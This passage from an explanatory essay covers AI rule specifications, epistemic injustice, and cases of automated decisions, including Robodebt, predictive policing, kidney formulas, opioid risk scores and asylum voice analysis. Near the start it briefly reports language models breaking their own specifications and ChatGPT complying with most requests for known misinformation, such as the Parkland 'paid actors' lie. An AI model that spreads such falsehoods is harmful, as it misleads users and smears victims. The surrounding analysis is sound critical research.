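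Even a rule with wide support can be unclear. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025), in *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, wrote more than 300,000 requests that forced a choice between two values, such as fairness and a company's profits. They gave the requests to 12 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, and the models' answers differed substantially in over 70,000 cases.

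Models from different companies might disagree because their makers want different things, so a comparison of five OpenAI models that were all supposed to follow the same Model Spec is more informative. When these models disagreed sharply on a request, all five were 5 to 13 times as likely to break the Spec together as on other requests. Disagreement between models can therefore help a company find the passages that need rewriting, and it costs much less than waiting for users to complain.

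The researchers also asked three models to judge whether answers complied with the Spec. The models' agreement was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. They disagreed in some cases because they interpreted particular phrases differently.

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested 16 models from six developers against more than 100 statements from the developers' own documents and found compliance gaps of up to 20%. OpenAI has since released its own tests of the Model Spec. It reports broad improvement over time but admits that its models do not yet fully reflect the document. When judges agree only moderately, a small rise in a compliance score could come from a change of judge.

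A team can run a small version of these tests on one important rule. It can write 20 borderline requests, ask several raters and two models to apply the rule separately, and read the cases where they disagree. The team should then resolve each disagreement in the specification itself. If it does so only in the raters' guidelines, the public rule will start to differ from the one raters apply.

### Whose concepts the rules use

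Some critics object to who writes the rules, so better wording would not satisfy them. In *Epistemic Injustice in Generative AI*, Kay, Kasirzadeh and Mohamed (2024) warn of a high risk of hermeneutical injustice when "dominant groups exclusively" write the rules of alignment, or fitting a model to human values. Kay and Mohamed worked at Google DeepMind and Kasirzadeh at Google Research, so the warning comes from inside the industry.

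Their argument starts with the web text that models learn from, which contains many voices and many prejudices. Companies then train the models to speak like an ideal assistant. A fairly small and powerful group defines that ideal and tends to mistake its own outlook for a neutral one. As a result, the assistant loses ways of describing experience that its makers do not share, and people who need them find it harder to make themselves understood.

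Kay and colleagues place this risk within a wider account of four wrongs:

- A model can amplify testimonial injustice by repeating prejudiced claims in a voice that people trust. In January 2023 testers asked ChatGPT for 100 pieces of known misinformation and it complied with 80 of the requests. One answer repeated the lie that grieving parents of children shot at a school in Parkland, Florida, were paid actors.
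- People can use a model to discredit others on purpose, as when users of the forum 4chan shared ways to make racist images with Microsoft's image generator.
- A model can misrepresent an experience it has no adequate way of interpreting. A blogger found that an image generator had given Native Americans and Japanese feudal warriors the same broad American grin.
- A model can give people worse information because of who they are. When researchers asked GPT-3.5 about Israeli airstrikes, it reported higher death tolls in Arabic than in Hebrew.

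All these examples involve systems from 2023 or earlier, so they do not describe the models of late 2026. None of them came from a written rule. The grins, for instance, probably reflect the photographs the generator learned from. The claim about who writes the rules is therefore plausible but has not been tested directly. To test it, researchers would need to train copies of the same model on specifications written by different groups, then compare how well the copies handled experiences that only some of those groups shared.

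The publicly drafted constitution comes closest to such a test, and Kay and colleagues cite it as an example of the pluralistic approach they favour. But everyone who took part lived in the United States, so although it could show whether ordinary Americans would write different rules from Anthropic's staff, it could reveal almost nothing about concepts from elsewhere.

In *A taxonomy of epistemic injustice in the context of AI*, Mollema (2025) proposes the term "generative hermeneutical erasure" for the gradual loss of a community's own ways of making sense of the world as language models suppress differences in how people think and form concepts. Mollema argues that models present a largely Western outlook as if it belonged to no particular culture, which makes other ways of knowing look inferior and gradually erodes them.

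Suppose the user who lost her father comes from a community where mourning lasts a year, certain relatives have set duties, and there is a word for a person in mourning. The chatbot translates the word as "grief" and recommends a counsellor. One such answer is merely unhelpful, but Mollema worries that after a great many, younger people might describe their own mourning in the chatbot's terms. Mollema's case for this is conceptual, and whether it happens depends on how far models change what their users believe.

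If a rater from that community had explained the word and the guideline writer had refused to use it, the wrong would instead be contributory injustice, and an identifiable person could have acted otherwise. Mollema adds that companies depend on the knowledge of low-paid data workers, many of them in poorer countries, but don't credit them in the finished product. A company could learn a lot about missing concepts by asking its raters, who are often the only people outside head office to read the guidelines closely.

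### What happens without a written rule

Defenders of published specifications can accept much of this criticism and still argue that a written rule gives people something to contest. OpenAI says that published rules force any change to be explicit. Mowshowitz noticed, for example, that the October version moved the rule on controlling a model's side effects from the highest level of authority to one that users can override. Nobody outside Meta could have traced a similar change in its standards. The argument is weaker for people who cannot read a long document in English or who have no influence over the company.

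When a specification leaves out a subject, the model falls back on patterns learned from its training data, so it still isn't neutral about that subject. Kay and colleagues stress that this data is full of prejudice and overrepresents groups that are already dominant online. Deleting the rule about professional help would not teach the chatbot the mourner's word, and it might make the chatbot worse for someone in real danger.

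But a rule can also do more harm than the habit it replaces, for example if it makes a chatbot give nearly all mourners a suggestion that suits only some of them. The distinction Askell and colleagues draw is useful here. A company could keep a firm rule for signs that someone may be suicidal, because the person might die if the chatbot missed those signs. In other conversations about loss, it could have the chatbot ask what kind of help the person wants before suggesting any, so that the mourner could explain her family's customs in her own words.

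## Checking what the rule does to later practice

A team can test a rule on borderline requests or old case files before release, but such tests do not show how the rule will change the work around it. Staff may stop doing checks that the system seems to make unnecessary, and the system's decisions may become data for its next version. Some rules also stay in use long after the original reason for them has gone, or spread into other products and into how users think.

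### Robodebt and the burden of proof

From 2015 to 2019 the Australian government pursued people for overpaid benefits through an automated scheme that became known as Robodebt. It relied on simple division, not machine learning. According to the official inquiry, excerpted in Self Employed Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission Report Excerpts*, the Department of Human Services compared the earnings people had reported while on benefits with those employers had reported to the tax office. If the figures differed, the department told the person to go online and explain. If the person did not reply or could not explain the difference, the system spread the employer's figure evenly over a period and calculated a debt from the result.

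Australian law bases benefits on what a person actually earns each fortnight, so the timing of pay matters. In a hypothetical example, the benefit is $500 a fortnight and falls by 50 cents for every dollar earned above $100. Maya works for the first half of the year and claims nothing. She then loses her job, claims the benefit and truthfully reports no income. Her employer's tax record shows $26,000 for the year.

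| | Fortnights 1–13 | Fortnights 14–26 |
|---|---|---|
| Maya's actual pay | $2,000 | $0 |
| Her averaged pay | $1,000 | $1,000 |
| Benefit she received | $0 | $500 |
| Benefit due on her actual pay | $0 | $500 |

Averaging gives her an imaginary income in the fortnights when she had none:

averaged pay = $26,000 / 26 = $1,000

benefit due = $500 − 0.5 × ($1,000 − $100) = $50

debt = 13 × ($500 − $50) = $5,850

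With the scheme's 10% penalty, the bill comes to $6,435, although Maya owes nothing. The same calculation would have been correct for someone who earned $1,000 every fortnight, so the method fails mostly for people with irregular work. Students are an obvious case, because the academic year does not coincide with the tax year (*Why robodebt's use of income averaging lacked basic common sense*, The Conversation).

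Officials rarely used averaging before Robodebt. According to the Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023), they usually had the person's agreement and other evidence that the income was regular. Compliance officers also examined the file and could ask employers for details. Robodebt kept averaging but dropped these checks, so the recipient had to disprove the debt, sometimes with payslips and bank statements from five years earlier. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* notes that the department had the power to demand those records itself.

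Officials had several warnings that the debts might be unlawful or inaccurate. In 2014 a government lawyer advised that debts calculated this way might not be consistent with the law. That year the department also compared averaged debts with manual calculations and found that just over 95% differed. Differences can be small or in the person's favour, so this does not mean that 95% of people were overcharged. But a later pilot implied that 60% of the planned interventions would produce debts that were probably inaccurate.

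Managers judged the scheme by how many reviews it completed and how much money it saved. By that standard, Maya's false debt would count as a success, with $5,850 saved. In January 2017, a long-serving benefits worker told a journalist about incorrect debts, and an official statement dismissed the claims. According to a summary of the complaint, the worker said staff could not check the system's results against evidence people had already supplied.

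The scheme continued until November 2019, as APRA's *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024) records. The royal commission, a public inquiry that reported in July 2023, found the scheme "neither fair nor legal". It also heard that a number of people had died by suicide after the department claimed they owed money. The government refunded $746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of $1.751 billion.

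On 23 June 2026 the Federal Court approved a further $475 million in compensation for about 125,000 Robodebt victims, according to SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026). This is an average of about $3,800 each, in addition to an earlier $112 million settlement. People had to register by 6 March 2026 to claim, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Notice of Proposed Settlement* (2025). AAP News' *Compensation payouts to robodebt victims to be tax free* reported that the payments were due before the end of 2026.

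Officials often defended averaging as a last resort for people who had not supplied better information. A reviewer should therefore find out how many people never reply and what happens to them. People may not reply because they have moved house, misunderstood the letter or lost their payslips, none of which is evidence of a debt.

### How patrols create the records that justify them

When a system learns from its own results, its errors can make its later calculations worse, which did not happen with Robodebt. Predictive policing software uses past incidents to suggest where to send officers. The officers record the crimes they find there, and those records go back into the software.

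Suppose two districts have exactly the same amount of crime, but police have recorded 600 incidents in district A and 400 in district B, perhaps because they used to patrol A more. Each day one officer visits one district, chosen at random in proportion to the records. In either district the officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident. At the start:

chance of visiting A = 600 / 1,000 = 0.6

expected new records in A = 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 a day

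expected new records in B = 0.4 × 0.1 = 0.04 a day

The new records arrive in the same 60:40 ratio as the old ones. After 1,000 days, we would expect the police to have found 100 more incidents, bringing the totals to about 660 records in A and 440 in B. A would still have 60% of the records, so the police would not have learned that the districts are equal.

Chance matters more when there are few starting records. In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing*, Ensign, Friedler and colleagues (2017) describe the process as drawing coloured balls from an urn, returning each ball and sometimes adding another of the same colour. They show that A's long-run share of patrols is a random draw from a beta distribution, a curve between 0 and 1 whose shape here depends only on the starting records. If A starts with six records and B with four, A ends up with more than half the patrols about 75%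 of the time and more than 70% about 27% of the time. If they start with 600 and 400, A's share will almost certainly stay close to 60%.

The result is more extreme if the crime rates in the two districts differ even slightly. If an officer has a 10% chance of finding an incident in A and an 11% chance in B, each visit to B is slightly more likely to add a record, and those records lead to more visits to B. Eventually the model sends every patrol to B, which would get about 52% of them if patrols were in proportion to crime.

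Kristian Lum and William Isaac showed the problem in *To Predict and Serve?* (2016) by simulating the use of PredPol, a commercial program, in Oakland, California. They combined police records with estimates of drug use from public health data. In the simulation, the software repeatedly sent police to the same neighbourhoods and targeted Black residents at about twice the rate of white residents, although estimated drug use was similar between the two groups.

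Ensign and colleagues used the same data to compare the two areas with the most recorded incidents. Based on estimated drug use, the area with more incidents should have received 56.7% of patrols, but their model eventually sent it all of them. Starting records can also be badly out of proportion to estimated drug use. Another area had only seven recorded incidents, compared with 609 in the area with the most, though its estimated drug use was about two-thirds as high.

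Their correction discards some of the incidents that officers discover, and a larger fraction of them where patrols are more frequent. It keeps each discovery with a probability equal to the share of patrols going to the other district.

| Over 1,000 days | District A | District B |
|---|---|---|
| Visits | 600 | 400 |
| Incidents found | 60 | 40 |
| Share of incidents kept | 40% | 60% |
| Incidents added to the records | 24 | 24 |

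*Expected numbers in the invented example if patrols stayed at 60:40.*

The equal districts now add equal numbers of records, so the old imbalance gradually fades. This works for unequal districts as well. Let s be A's share of patrols, and let a and b be the chances of finding an incident on a visit to A or B. Then

records kept from A = s × a × (1 − s)

records kept from B = (1 − s) × b × s

Both lines contain s × (1 − s), which cancels when we compare them. This leaves the ratio a to b, which doesn't depend on the patrol pattern. A team can apply the correction to the software's inputs without seeing its code. When Ensign and colleagues did this in a simulation of PredPol, its predictions fluctuated noisily around the correct split. A team could also give records less weight where patrols are more frequent, instead of throwing some away.

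Crimes that residents report do not depend on patrols as directly, so the team should keep them. Including them reduced the error in the simulations but did not remove it.

The correction assumes that an officer is equally likely to notice and record a given offence in either district. If officers search more people on each visit to A, A will look more criminal than it is, and the correction will preserve that mistake. Ensign and colleagues also assume that a district with a tenth of the crime should get a tenth of the police, which is a value judgement. Because these are simulations, they show how a loop can arise but not how often it has happened in real cities.

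Welfare offices and employers can face the same problem, since they learn most about the people they choose to investigate or hire. Random checks like those Amsterdam proposed can help here too.

### A race multiplier in kidney tests

A rule can also stay in place because nobody has a reason to revisit it. A clear example from outside AI is a formula that doctors use to estimate how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. The formula starts with the blood level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle, and adjusts for age and sex. Lower results mean worse kidney function. A widely used American version from 1999 also multiplied the result for Black patients, by 1.212 in its best-known form.

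In the United States, an adult can start building up waiting time for a kidney transplant when the estimate falls to 20 or below, or when dialysis begins. Two patients of the same age and sex with the same blood test could therefore get different answers:

patient not recorded as Black: 17, which qualifies

patient recorded as Black: 17 × 1.212 = 20.6, which does not

To qualify at a threshold of 20, a Black patient's result had to fall to 16.5 before it was multiplied by 1.212. A formula published in 2009 used a smaller multiplier, 1.159, which would turn a result of 17 into 19.7, low enough to qualify. A patient's place in the queue could depend on which formula the laboratory had installed.

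The multiplier came from a study that also measured kidney function directly. At the same measured function, Black participants had higher creatinine on average, and the researchers suggested that greater muscle mass might explain the difference. But only about one participant in eight was Black, and the evidence about muscle was thin. Later research found that body composition did not fully explain the difference. By then, laboratory software was using the multiplier, applying an average difference between two groups to every individual, including people of mixed ancestry.

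In September 2021 a task force of two American kidney organisations recommended a new formula that leaves out race. In 2022 the national transplant network required hospitals to stop using race-based estimates. From January 2023 it also required them to identify Black patients whom the old formula had delayed and to backdate their waiting time.

By March 2024, more than 14,300 Black patients had gained an average of about two years of waiting time, according to figures the network's operator gave to the Associated Press. This fits an earlier estimate by Zelnick and colleagues (2021) that removing the multiplier would bring Black patients to the threshold a median of 1.9 years sooner. More than 2,800 of the patients with adjusted waiting times had received a transplant by March 2024, though some would have received one anyway.

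Inker and colleagues, who published the new formula in 2021, found that it typically underestimated kidney function by 3.6 points in Black people and overestimated it by 3.9 points in others. The 2009 formula had overestimated it by 3.7 points in Black people and by only 0.5 in others. The change made the errors more similar in size but increased them for non-Black patients. Doctors also use these estimates to set drug doses, which is a reason to judge the formula separately for each use, not only by its effect on transplant lists.

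The backdating is as important as the new formula. Deleting the multiplier without backdating would have helped future patients but left those already on the list two years behind. When a team corrects a rule, a reviewer should ask who has already lost something because of the old rule, and whether the records are good enough to find them.

### From a model's answers to its users' beliefs

Laboratories spread the kidney formula by installing the same calculation. A language model's rules can spread faster because many companies build products on the same few models. A developer who adds a chatbot to a bereavement charity's website may also import the model maker's view of when a grieving person needs a counsellor, without having read the maker's specification.

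The rule may then influence how users think, as Mollema fears. In *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, Qiu, He and colleagues (2025) study a related loop in which a model learns beliefs from people, repeats them to other people and then learns from those people in turn. They use "lock-in" to mean that one set of beliefs becomes dominant and very hard to dislodge.

The loop is dangerous because people count the same evidence twice. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that a diet works, and the company later trains on such conversations. When the next version recommends the diet, the user takes this as independent confirmation, although it partly repeats what the user said before. In Qiu and colleagues' mathematical model, a group ends up with a confident false belief if

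number of users × weight the model gives each user × weight each user gives the model > 1

With 100 users, lock-in only requires both weights to be slightly above 0.1. But lock-in is not inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, because people give less weight to each voice as a group grows. Fact-checking also works against it, as does knowledge the model gains from other sources.

Qiu and colleagues simulated the process in words with 100 imaginary people, all played by a small language model. These agents started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same language model, which summarised the group's own views. On each topic, opinions converged towards one extreme, and the pattern held across eight runs.

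The experiment used simulated agents, so no real person changed their mind. The researchers told the agents how far to trust the authority and gave them no new evidence about the topics. The simulation shows that lock-in is possible under those conditions, and that diversity of views can disappear well before the end.

For evidence about real users, they analysed 837,989 conversations from a site that gave people access to ChatGPT for a year. They measured how varied the ideas in users' messages were, concentrating on morality, politics and religion. Variety fell over the year among people using GPT-4 but rose among those using GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the main measure, the trend also turned downwards each of the three times a new model version replaced an old one. Results on other measures were mostly similar, but were unclear for one of the three changes.

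Qiu and colleagues then followed the most active 1% of users and controlled for language, activity and other factors. All six measures pointed to less variety after updates, but only two of the results were statistically significant. They call the evidence early-stage and are not certain why the drops occurred. People may have started using the chatbot for different tasks, and someone who raises fewer moral topics has not necessarily adopted the chatbot's opinions. The models studied date from 2023 and early 2024.

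The study did not test whether a particular written rule changes beliefs. A company could test this by randomly giving some users a version of the system without the rule, then comparing how both groups describe the subject months later. Qiu and colleagues suggest that outside researchers could run similar trials with a browser extension that alters a chatbot's answers.

### Do formal rules entrench bias?

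These cases seem to support people who distrust formal rules, since in each a fixed procedure repeated an error on a large scale. A study of child welfare in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, also seems to support that distrust. When someone reports possible abuse or neglect in the county, a call worker sees a risk score from an algorithm and decides whether to recommend an investigation. Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) examined four years of these decisions and interviewed workers for *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*.

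If the algorithm alone had decided, the investigation rate would have been 20 percentage points higher for Black children than for white children, compared with 9 points higher with the workers' decisions. Workers said they considered the family's whole situation and allowed for things the algorithm handled badly. In an earlier study of the same county, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) found that workers were less likely to follow a score when a technical fault had made it wrong, even though nobody had told them about the fault.

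The 20-point gap is hypothetical, because the county never let the algorithm decide alone. The comparison also doesn't show whether workers would have had a smaller gap without any score. A smaller gap isn't necessarily an improvement, because workers could narrow it by dismissing reports about Black children who were in real danger. Cheng and colleagues' results on accuracy were less clear than those on disparity.

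Discretion can also widen racial disparities. Albright (2019), in *If You Give a Judge a Risk Score*, studied a Kentucky reform that recommended release without cash bail for defendants with low or moderate risk scores. Judges were more likely to override that recommendation for Black defendants than for white defendants with similar scores.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and colleagues argue in *Discrimination in the Age of Algorithms* (2018) that discrimination is easier to find in algorithms, which are not necessarily fair, than in human decisions, if the law makes organisations keep the necessary records. A manager who rejects a job applicant can give a plausible reason afterwards, and may not know whether race played a part. With an algorithm, an investigator can examine the target and the training data, change one fact about a person and run the case again, as Collier did at St George's.

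Mullainathan has investigated bias in both people and algorithms. He and Marianne Bertrand sent employers about 5,000 invented CVs and found that those with typically white names received 50% more replies. He also worked on Obermeyer's study of the hospital algorithm. That team could identify the cause of the bias and test another prediction target on the same data, but there is no comparable way to retrain thousands of recruiters.

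A rule that is easy to repair can still go unrepaired. The kidney multiplier was a single number in a published formula, yet it lasted for 22 years. Robodebt's rule was simple enough to check with one worked example, but officials left averaging out of the proposal that went to Cabinet. Self Employed Australia's extracts include the finding that two departments acted to deceive the Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government. *Towards Meaningful Transparency in Civic AI Systems* (Murray-Rust, Alfrink and Zaga, 2025) argues that transparency should connect understanding with the possibility of action. Someone has to be able to see the rule, recognise the error and make the organisation correct it.

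The choice between a rule and discretion therefore depends mainly on whether staff have relevant information that the system lacks. Allegheny's workers could consider details of a report that the score left out. A judge who has much the same information as the algorithm has less to add, and more room for prejudice. Staff also need time to use what they know, which they will not have if a manager expects them to clear hundreds of cases a day.

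An organisation can test whether workers' overrides add useful knowledge by recording the system's recommendation, the worker's decision and what happened later. Suppose workers cancel 100 recommended investigations, and independent reviewers assess the cases without knowing which ones workers cancelled. If the reviewers find that only five of those 100 families needed help, the workers are probably adding useful knowledge. If they find that 40 did, the overrides need limits or better guidance. The organisation should compare the results separately for each group of families, because workers may be good at spotting false alarms in one group and too ready to dismiss real danger in another.

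### What to monitor after launch

A reviewer can ask for the following records from the first day of use. They are much harder to reconstruct later.

| What to record | Warning sign |
|---|---|
| People who do not reply, and the result | The system decides against them by default |
| Challenges and their outcomes, by group | Many succeed, or a heavily affected group makes almost none |
| How each new case entered the data | Most cases come from the system's own selections |
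| Staff overrides, with reasons and later results | Staff never override, or do so mainly for one group |
| The reason and review date for each fixed number | Nobody can explain the number |
| Other teams or products that use the output | Someone relies on it for a purpose nobody has tested |

Some of these figures are easy to misread. If a system issues 1,000 debts, 20 people challenge them and 16 win, the error rate could be anywhere from 1.6% to 99.6%. People with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, but others with equally strong cases may have lost their records or given up. To estimate the error rate, staff should check a random sample of the debts that nobody challenged, and seek the missing evidence themselves.

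A system that decides more cases needs a larger sample. If a check of 300 random cases finds no errors, the true error rate could still be about 1%. Robodebt began with 866,857 possible overpayments, so a 1% error rate would have meant more than 8,000 wrong decisions. Checking a larger sample may cost less than refunding people who were wrongly charged.

People outside the team that runs the system should also see its results. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that the government consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness, bias and usability. It also recommended that anyone affected have a clear way to seek review, and that outside experts have access to the rules. An organisation can apply the same principle before any law requires it by naming someone outside the project who can suspend the system.

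## Judging whether people have been wronged as knowers

An organisation that monitors its system can learn how often the system is wrong and who is harmed by its mistakes. It is harder to tell whether anyone has suffered an epistemic injustice. In Fricker's account, testimonial injustice requires a prejudiced hearer, and a prejudice is a judgement that resists counterevidence because the hearer has an emotional stake in it. A formula has no emotional stake, and if a doctor disbelieves a patient because of a risk score, but would have believed it over any other patient too, it is hard to say who was prejudiced.

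### Finding the prejudice

One partial answer is that the prejudice belongs to people connected with the program. Designers may choose inputs because of a stereotype, or staff may use a score as cover for a suspicion they already had. At St George's, the panel's prejudice reached applicants through a program that had no attitudes. This cannot explain every case because, as Miragoli (2024) points out in *Conformism, Ignorance & Injustice*, developers themselves often fail to understand why a model has picked up a prejudice.

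Other philosophers look at institutions. In 2012 Elizabeth Anderson urged her colleagues to ask what would make institutions, as well as individuals, epistemically just. On this view, a benefits office could wrong claimants through a procedure that gives their explanations no weight, even if no employee is prejudiced.

In *Epistemic Injustice and Data Science Technologies*, Symons and Alvarado (2022) take up Anderson's suggestion and mostly blame opacity, meaning that people cannot see or understand how a system reaches its results. Their main case is Glenn Rodriguez, a prisoner in New York with an excellent record of rehabilitation. The parole board denied him parole, citing his COMPAS score. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, but Rodriguez compared his answers and score with those of other prisoners and worked out that one question had probably counted heavily against him. His supervisor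 agreed and wrote to the authorities, with no effect.

Neither Rodriguez nor the parole board could see inside COMPAS, but Rodriguez was the one who had to stay in prison because of it. Symons and Alvarado argue that he suffered a hermeneutical injustice because he could not at first understand what had happened to him. They also argue that the authorities then gave his supervisor less credibility than the score. The first claim has the same weakness as in the St George's case, because Rodriguez lacked information, not a concept. The second is stronger, though nobody without access to the formula can check whether Rodriguez was right about the question.

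Symons and Alvarado apply the same idea to a much more privileged person. In an imagined case, a university dean decides not to make a counter-offer to an art historian because software reports that losing her would not hurt the university's reputation. The head of department objects because such software often neglects exhibition catalogues, which art historians value highly. Symons and Alvarado call this a mild testimonial injustice, because the dean overrides an expert who is lower in the hierarchy. They add that if the software judged the work better, the head should defer to it and would suffer no harm. That seems right, but they apply the term "testimonial injustice" too broadly. If low rank can take the place of prejudice, almost any manager who trusts a bad spreadsheet over an employee commits an epistemic injustice.

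Milano and Prunkl, in *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice*, focus more on what people can learn from one another. Fricker's example of sexual harassment draws on the experience of Carmita Wood, who came to understand what had happened to her after speaking to Lin Farley at Cornell University. Farley had discussed unwanted advances with her students. Personalised systems make it difficult to compare experiences in this way, a condition Milano and Prunkl call epistemic fragmentation. A woman who sees only adverts for low-paid jobs does not know which adverts men see, so she cannot tell that the concept of sex discrimination, which she already has, applies to her. Milano and Prunkl count this fragmentation as hermeneutical injustice when it falls mainly on disadvantaged groups. Their definition is wider than Fricker's, and one could object that the woman is only missing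 a fact, which a simple comparison of adverts would supply.

Miragoli's answer deals with the puzzle most directly, because it does not require anyone to hold the prejudice. It treats prejudice as a flaw in the information a system learns from. Machine learning favours common patterns simply because they are common, which Miragoli calls epistemic conformism. In one invented example, a girl developing feelings for other girls searches online for help and finds mostly sexualised material made from a heterosexual point of view. She cannot carry out her inquiry, though nobody meant to stop her. Mollema has similar worries about language models, as do Kay and colleagues.

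But Miragoli accepts that conformism is neutral in itself, since it would screen out rare neo-Nazi claims just as it would a minority's knowledge. It becomes harmful when the common material is biased. Much of the evidence for that bias comes from search engines and language models that date from 2021 or earlier, and a current chatbot might well give the girl a helpful answer.

Each theory sends a reviewer to look for different evidence.

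| Where the fault may lie | Evidence to look for |
|---|---|
| Designers or users | Staff doubt some people more than others with the same score and the same explanation |
| The institution | The procedure has no step at which anyone considers the person's account |
| Opacity | Someone has relevant evidence but cannot find out what to challenge |
| Fragmentation | People recognise unfair treatment as soon as they compare results |
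| Conformity | The system handles uncommon accounts badly, and the data leaves out the group that gives them |

### Opioid risk scores and patients' pain

Opioids are strong painkillers that can cause addiction and fatal overdoses, so American states keep databases of who receives them. In more than 20 states the database includes NarxCare, a commercial program that scores each patient's risk. Pozzi (2023), in *Automated opioid risk scores*, retells a case reported by the journalist Maia Szalavitz. Kathryn, a young woman with endometriosis, went to hospital in severe abdominal pain and received opioids. A couple of days later the hospital discharged her without explanation, though she was still unwell, and her gynaecologist refused to keep treating her. Her risk score was very high, and nobody had told her she had one.

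The manufacturer says doctors should not refuse patients medicine because of the score alone. Pozzi replies that a doctor who prescribes opioids to a high-scoring patient risks getting a reputation for overprescribing and even losing their licence. Seeing several doctors can raise the score, but people with complicated illnesses often need to see several.

It is unclear what else raises the score. Pozzi lists the distance a patient travels, the method of payment, criminal history and past sexual abuse. The manufacturer's September 2023 documentation, as summarised in *Algorithmic opacity in opioid risk scoring* (Wang, Stofer and colleagues, 2026), instead describes a fairly simple formula based on doses and the numbers of prescribers and pharmacies. The two accounts may refer to different versions of the score, or the documentation may be incomplete, so a reviewer should not assume that the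 current score uses a patient's history of sexual abuse.

Pozzi argues that the system causes hermeneutical injustice when three conditions hold. First, it has authority it does not deserve, because people cannot oversee or contest it. Second, this authority makes it harder for patients and doctors to understand and discuss the situation. Third, this results in a considerable disadvantage, above all for groups that already have little say in shaping shared concepts. The software then determines what counts as a risky patient, which Pozzi calls automated hermeneutical appropriation. Kathryn certainly could not make sense of her discharge at the time. But once she knew about the score, she could presumably explain in ordinary words why it was wrong, so her case is a clearer example of secrecy than of a missing concept.

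The testimonial version of the argument seems stronger. *Machine Learning-Induced Epistemic Injustice in Medicine and Healthcare* (Pozzi, 2024) describes a doctor who by default believes a risk score over the patient's account and withholds medicine. Pozzi holds that this devalues the patient's word whether or not the score is accurate in that case.

Whether the doctor is wrong to disbelieve Kathryn depends on what the score measures. The manufacturer built the published model by comparing more than 5,000 people who died of accidental overdoses with 500,000 patients who did not. The model estimates the risk of a fatal overdose, not whether Kathryn is in pain. Even if the score were perfectly accurate, it would give her doctor reason to worry about the dose but not to doubt her pain.

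The score may also flag many patients wrongly. The manufacturer reports a precision of 0.75, which means that 75 of every 100 flagged patients belong to the group the model is meant to identify. Wang and colleagues rebuilt the model from its documentation, tried several more complex methods and added information on patients' neighbourhoods. Their models had a precision between 0.01 and 0.32 on California's prescription records and a national insurance database. At 0.32, about two-thirds of the flags would be false alarms. The researchers had to predict different outcomes, such as starting treatment for opioid addiction, so they do not claim that NarxCare's own scores are wrong.

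The most worrying evidence comes from a 2021 test, cited in *Privilege Under Review* (Hummel, 2026), that compared one NarxCare measure with a standard questionnaire on drug misuse. The patients the measure wrongly flagged were more likely to report disability, poor health and severe pain, and a doctor most needs to hear the accounts of patients like these.

### Voice analysis of asylum seekers in Germany

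Germany's Federal Office for Migration and Refugees has used software called DIAS since 2017 to estimate which dialect an asylum seeker speaks. According to Verfassungsblog's *Where Are You Really From?* (2026), staff use it when an applicant over 14 has no identity papers or has papers that look false. The applicant describes a picture over the phone for two or three minutes. The software compares the recording with models of Dari, Persian and five Arabic dialects, then gives probabilities such as 85% Gulf Arabic and 10% Levantine. Staff use the result to assess where the applicant comes from and to prepare questions for the hearing.

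The agency puts the software's recognition rate at up to 85%. How much a result should count against someone also depends on how many applicants give a false origin. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 applicants do, that everyone speaks one of the dialects in the software, and that the wrong dialect always points to the wrong region. Then:

truthful applicants whom the software contradicts = 950 × 0.15 ≈ 143

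false claims that the software exposes = 50 × 0.85 ≈ 43

About three-quarters of the contradictions would concern people who were telling the truth. If half of all applicants gave a false origin, that share would be 15%. An official who treats every contradiction as a sign of lying therefore relies on an assumption about how many asylum seekers lie, as well as on the software.

Maitra (2025), in *Voice AI and Hermeneutical Injustice at the Border*, identifies three ways in which DIAS distorts the idea of a legitimate asylum seeker. Its American datasets favour Westernised forms of Arabic. It treats the sound of a voice as a reliable sign of origin, although speech also varies with class and personal history. It is also less accurate for rarer dialects, so their speakers are more likely to look like frauds. Maitra draws on the sociologist Erving Goffman, who held that people present themselves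 in roles their audience already expects. Software now sets part of that expectation in the same way every time. Applicants who cannot meet it may struggle to be seen, or to see themselves, as deserving protection. Maitra considers this a hermeneutical injustice.

Earlier researchers described the use of DIAS in terms closer to testimonial injustice, and that description seems to fit better. Someone who grew up in Aleppo knows it and can say so plainly, but an official may not believe them. Maitra's claim about how applicants see themselves needs evidence from applicants, whom Maitra plans to interview.

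The evidence for the testimonial claim is also incomplete. To establish the claim, a reviewer would need to know whether officials give the result more weight than its accuracy justifies, and whether they do so because they distrust asylum seekers. Verfassungsblog reports that the agency could not say precisely how the result affects decisions and does not specifically train staff about overreliance on software. Applicants may object at their hearing and offer other evidence, an opportunity Kathryn did not have, but they cannot examine how the software classified them. In June 2026, no court case about DIAS was pending, and the agency had not published the results of a 2024 outside evaluation.

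Miragoli also uses an asylum example, but an invented one, in which a fully automated German system rejects an Ethiopian man's true story. The system registers his words as a request for asylum, but they don't have the effect he was entitled to. Miragoli calls this testimonial spurning, to distinguish it from cases in which nobody recognises that the speaker is telling them anything. In the real procedure an official decides, so a reviewer would have to find out whether an applicant's objection ever changes the outcome.

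### Hummel's challenge

Hummel accepts that epistemic injustice probably happens in medicine and that AI could make it worse. But he objects to writers who assume it has happened in a particular case, and he makes three demands.

The first is evidence that prejudice caused the disbelief. Research on automation bias, the tendency to accept a computer's output too readily, is much better, but a doctor who always defers to the computer is not necessarily prejudiced against the patient. Switching to another theory doesn't help, because whatever that theory puts in place of prejudice also needs evidence. Hummel notes that Brent Kious and colleagues consider most concerns about epistemic injustice in healthcare unfounded and think that too much emphasis on it could seriously harm patients, but he does not take a side.

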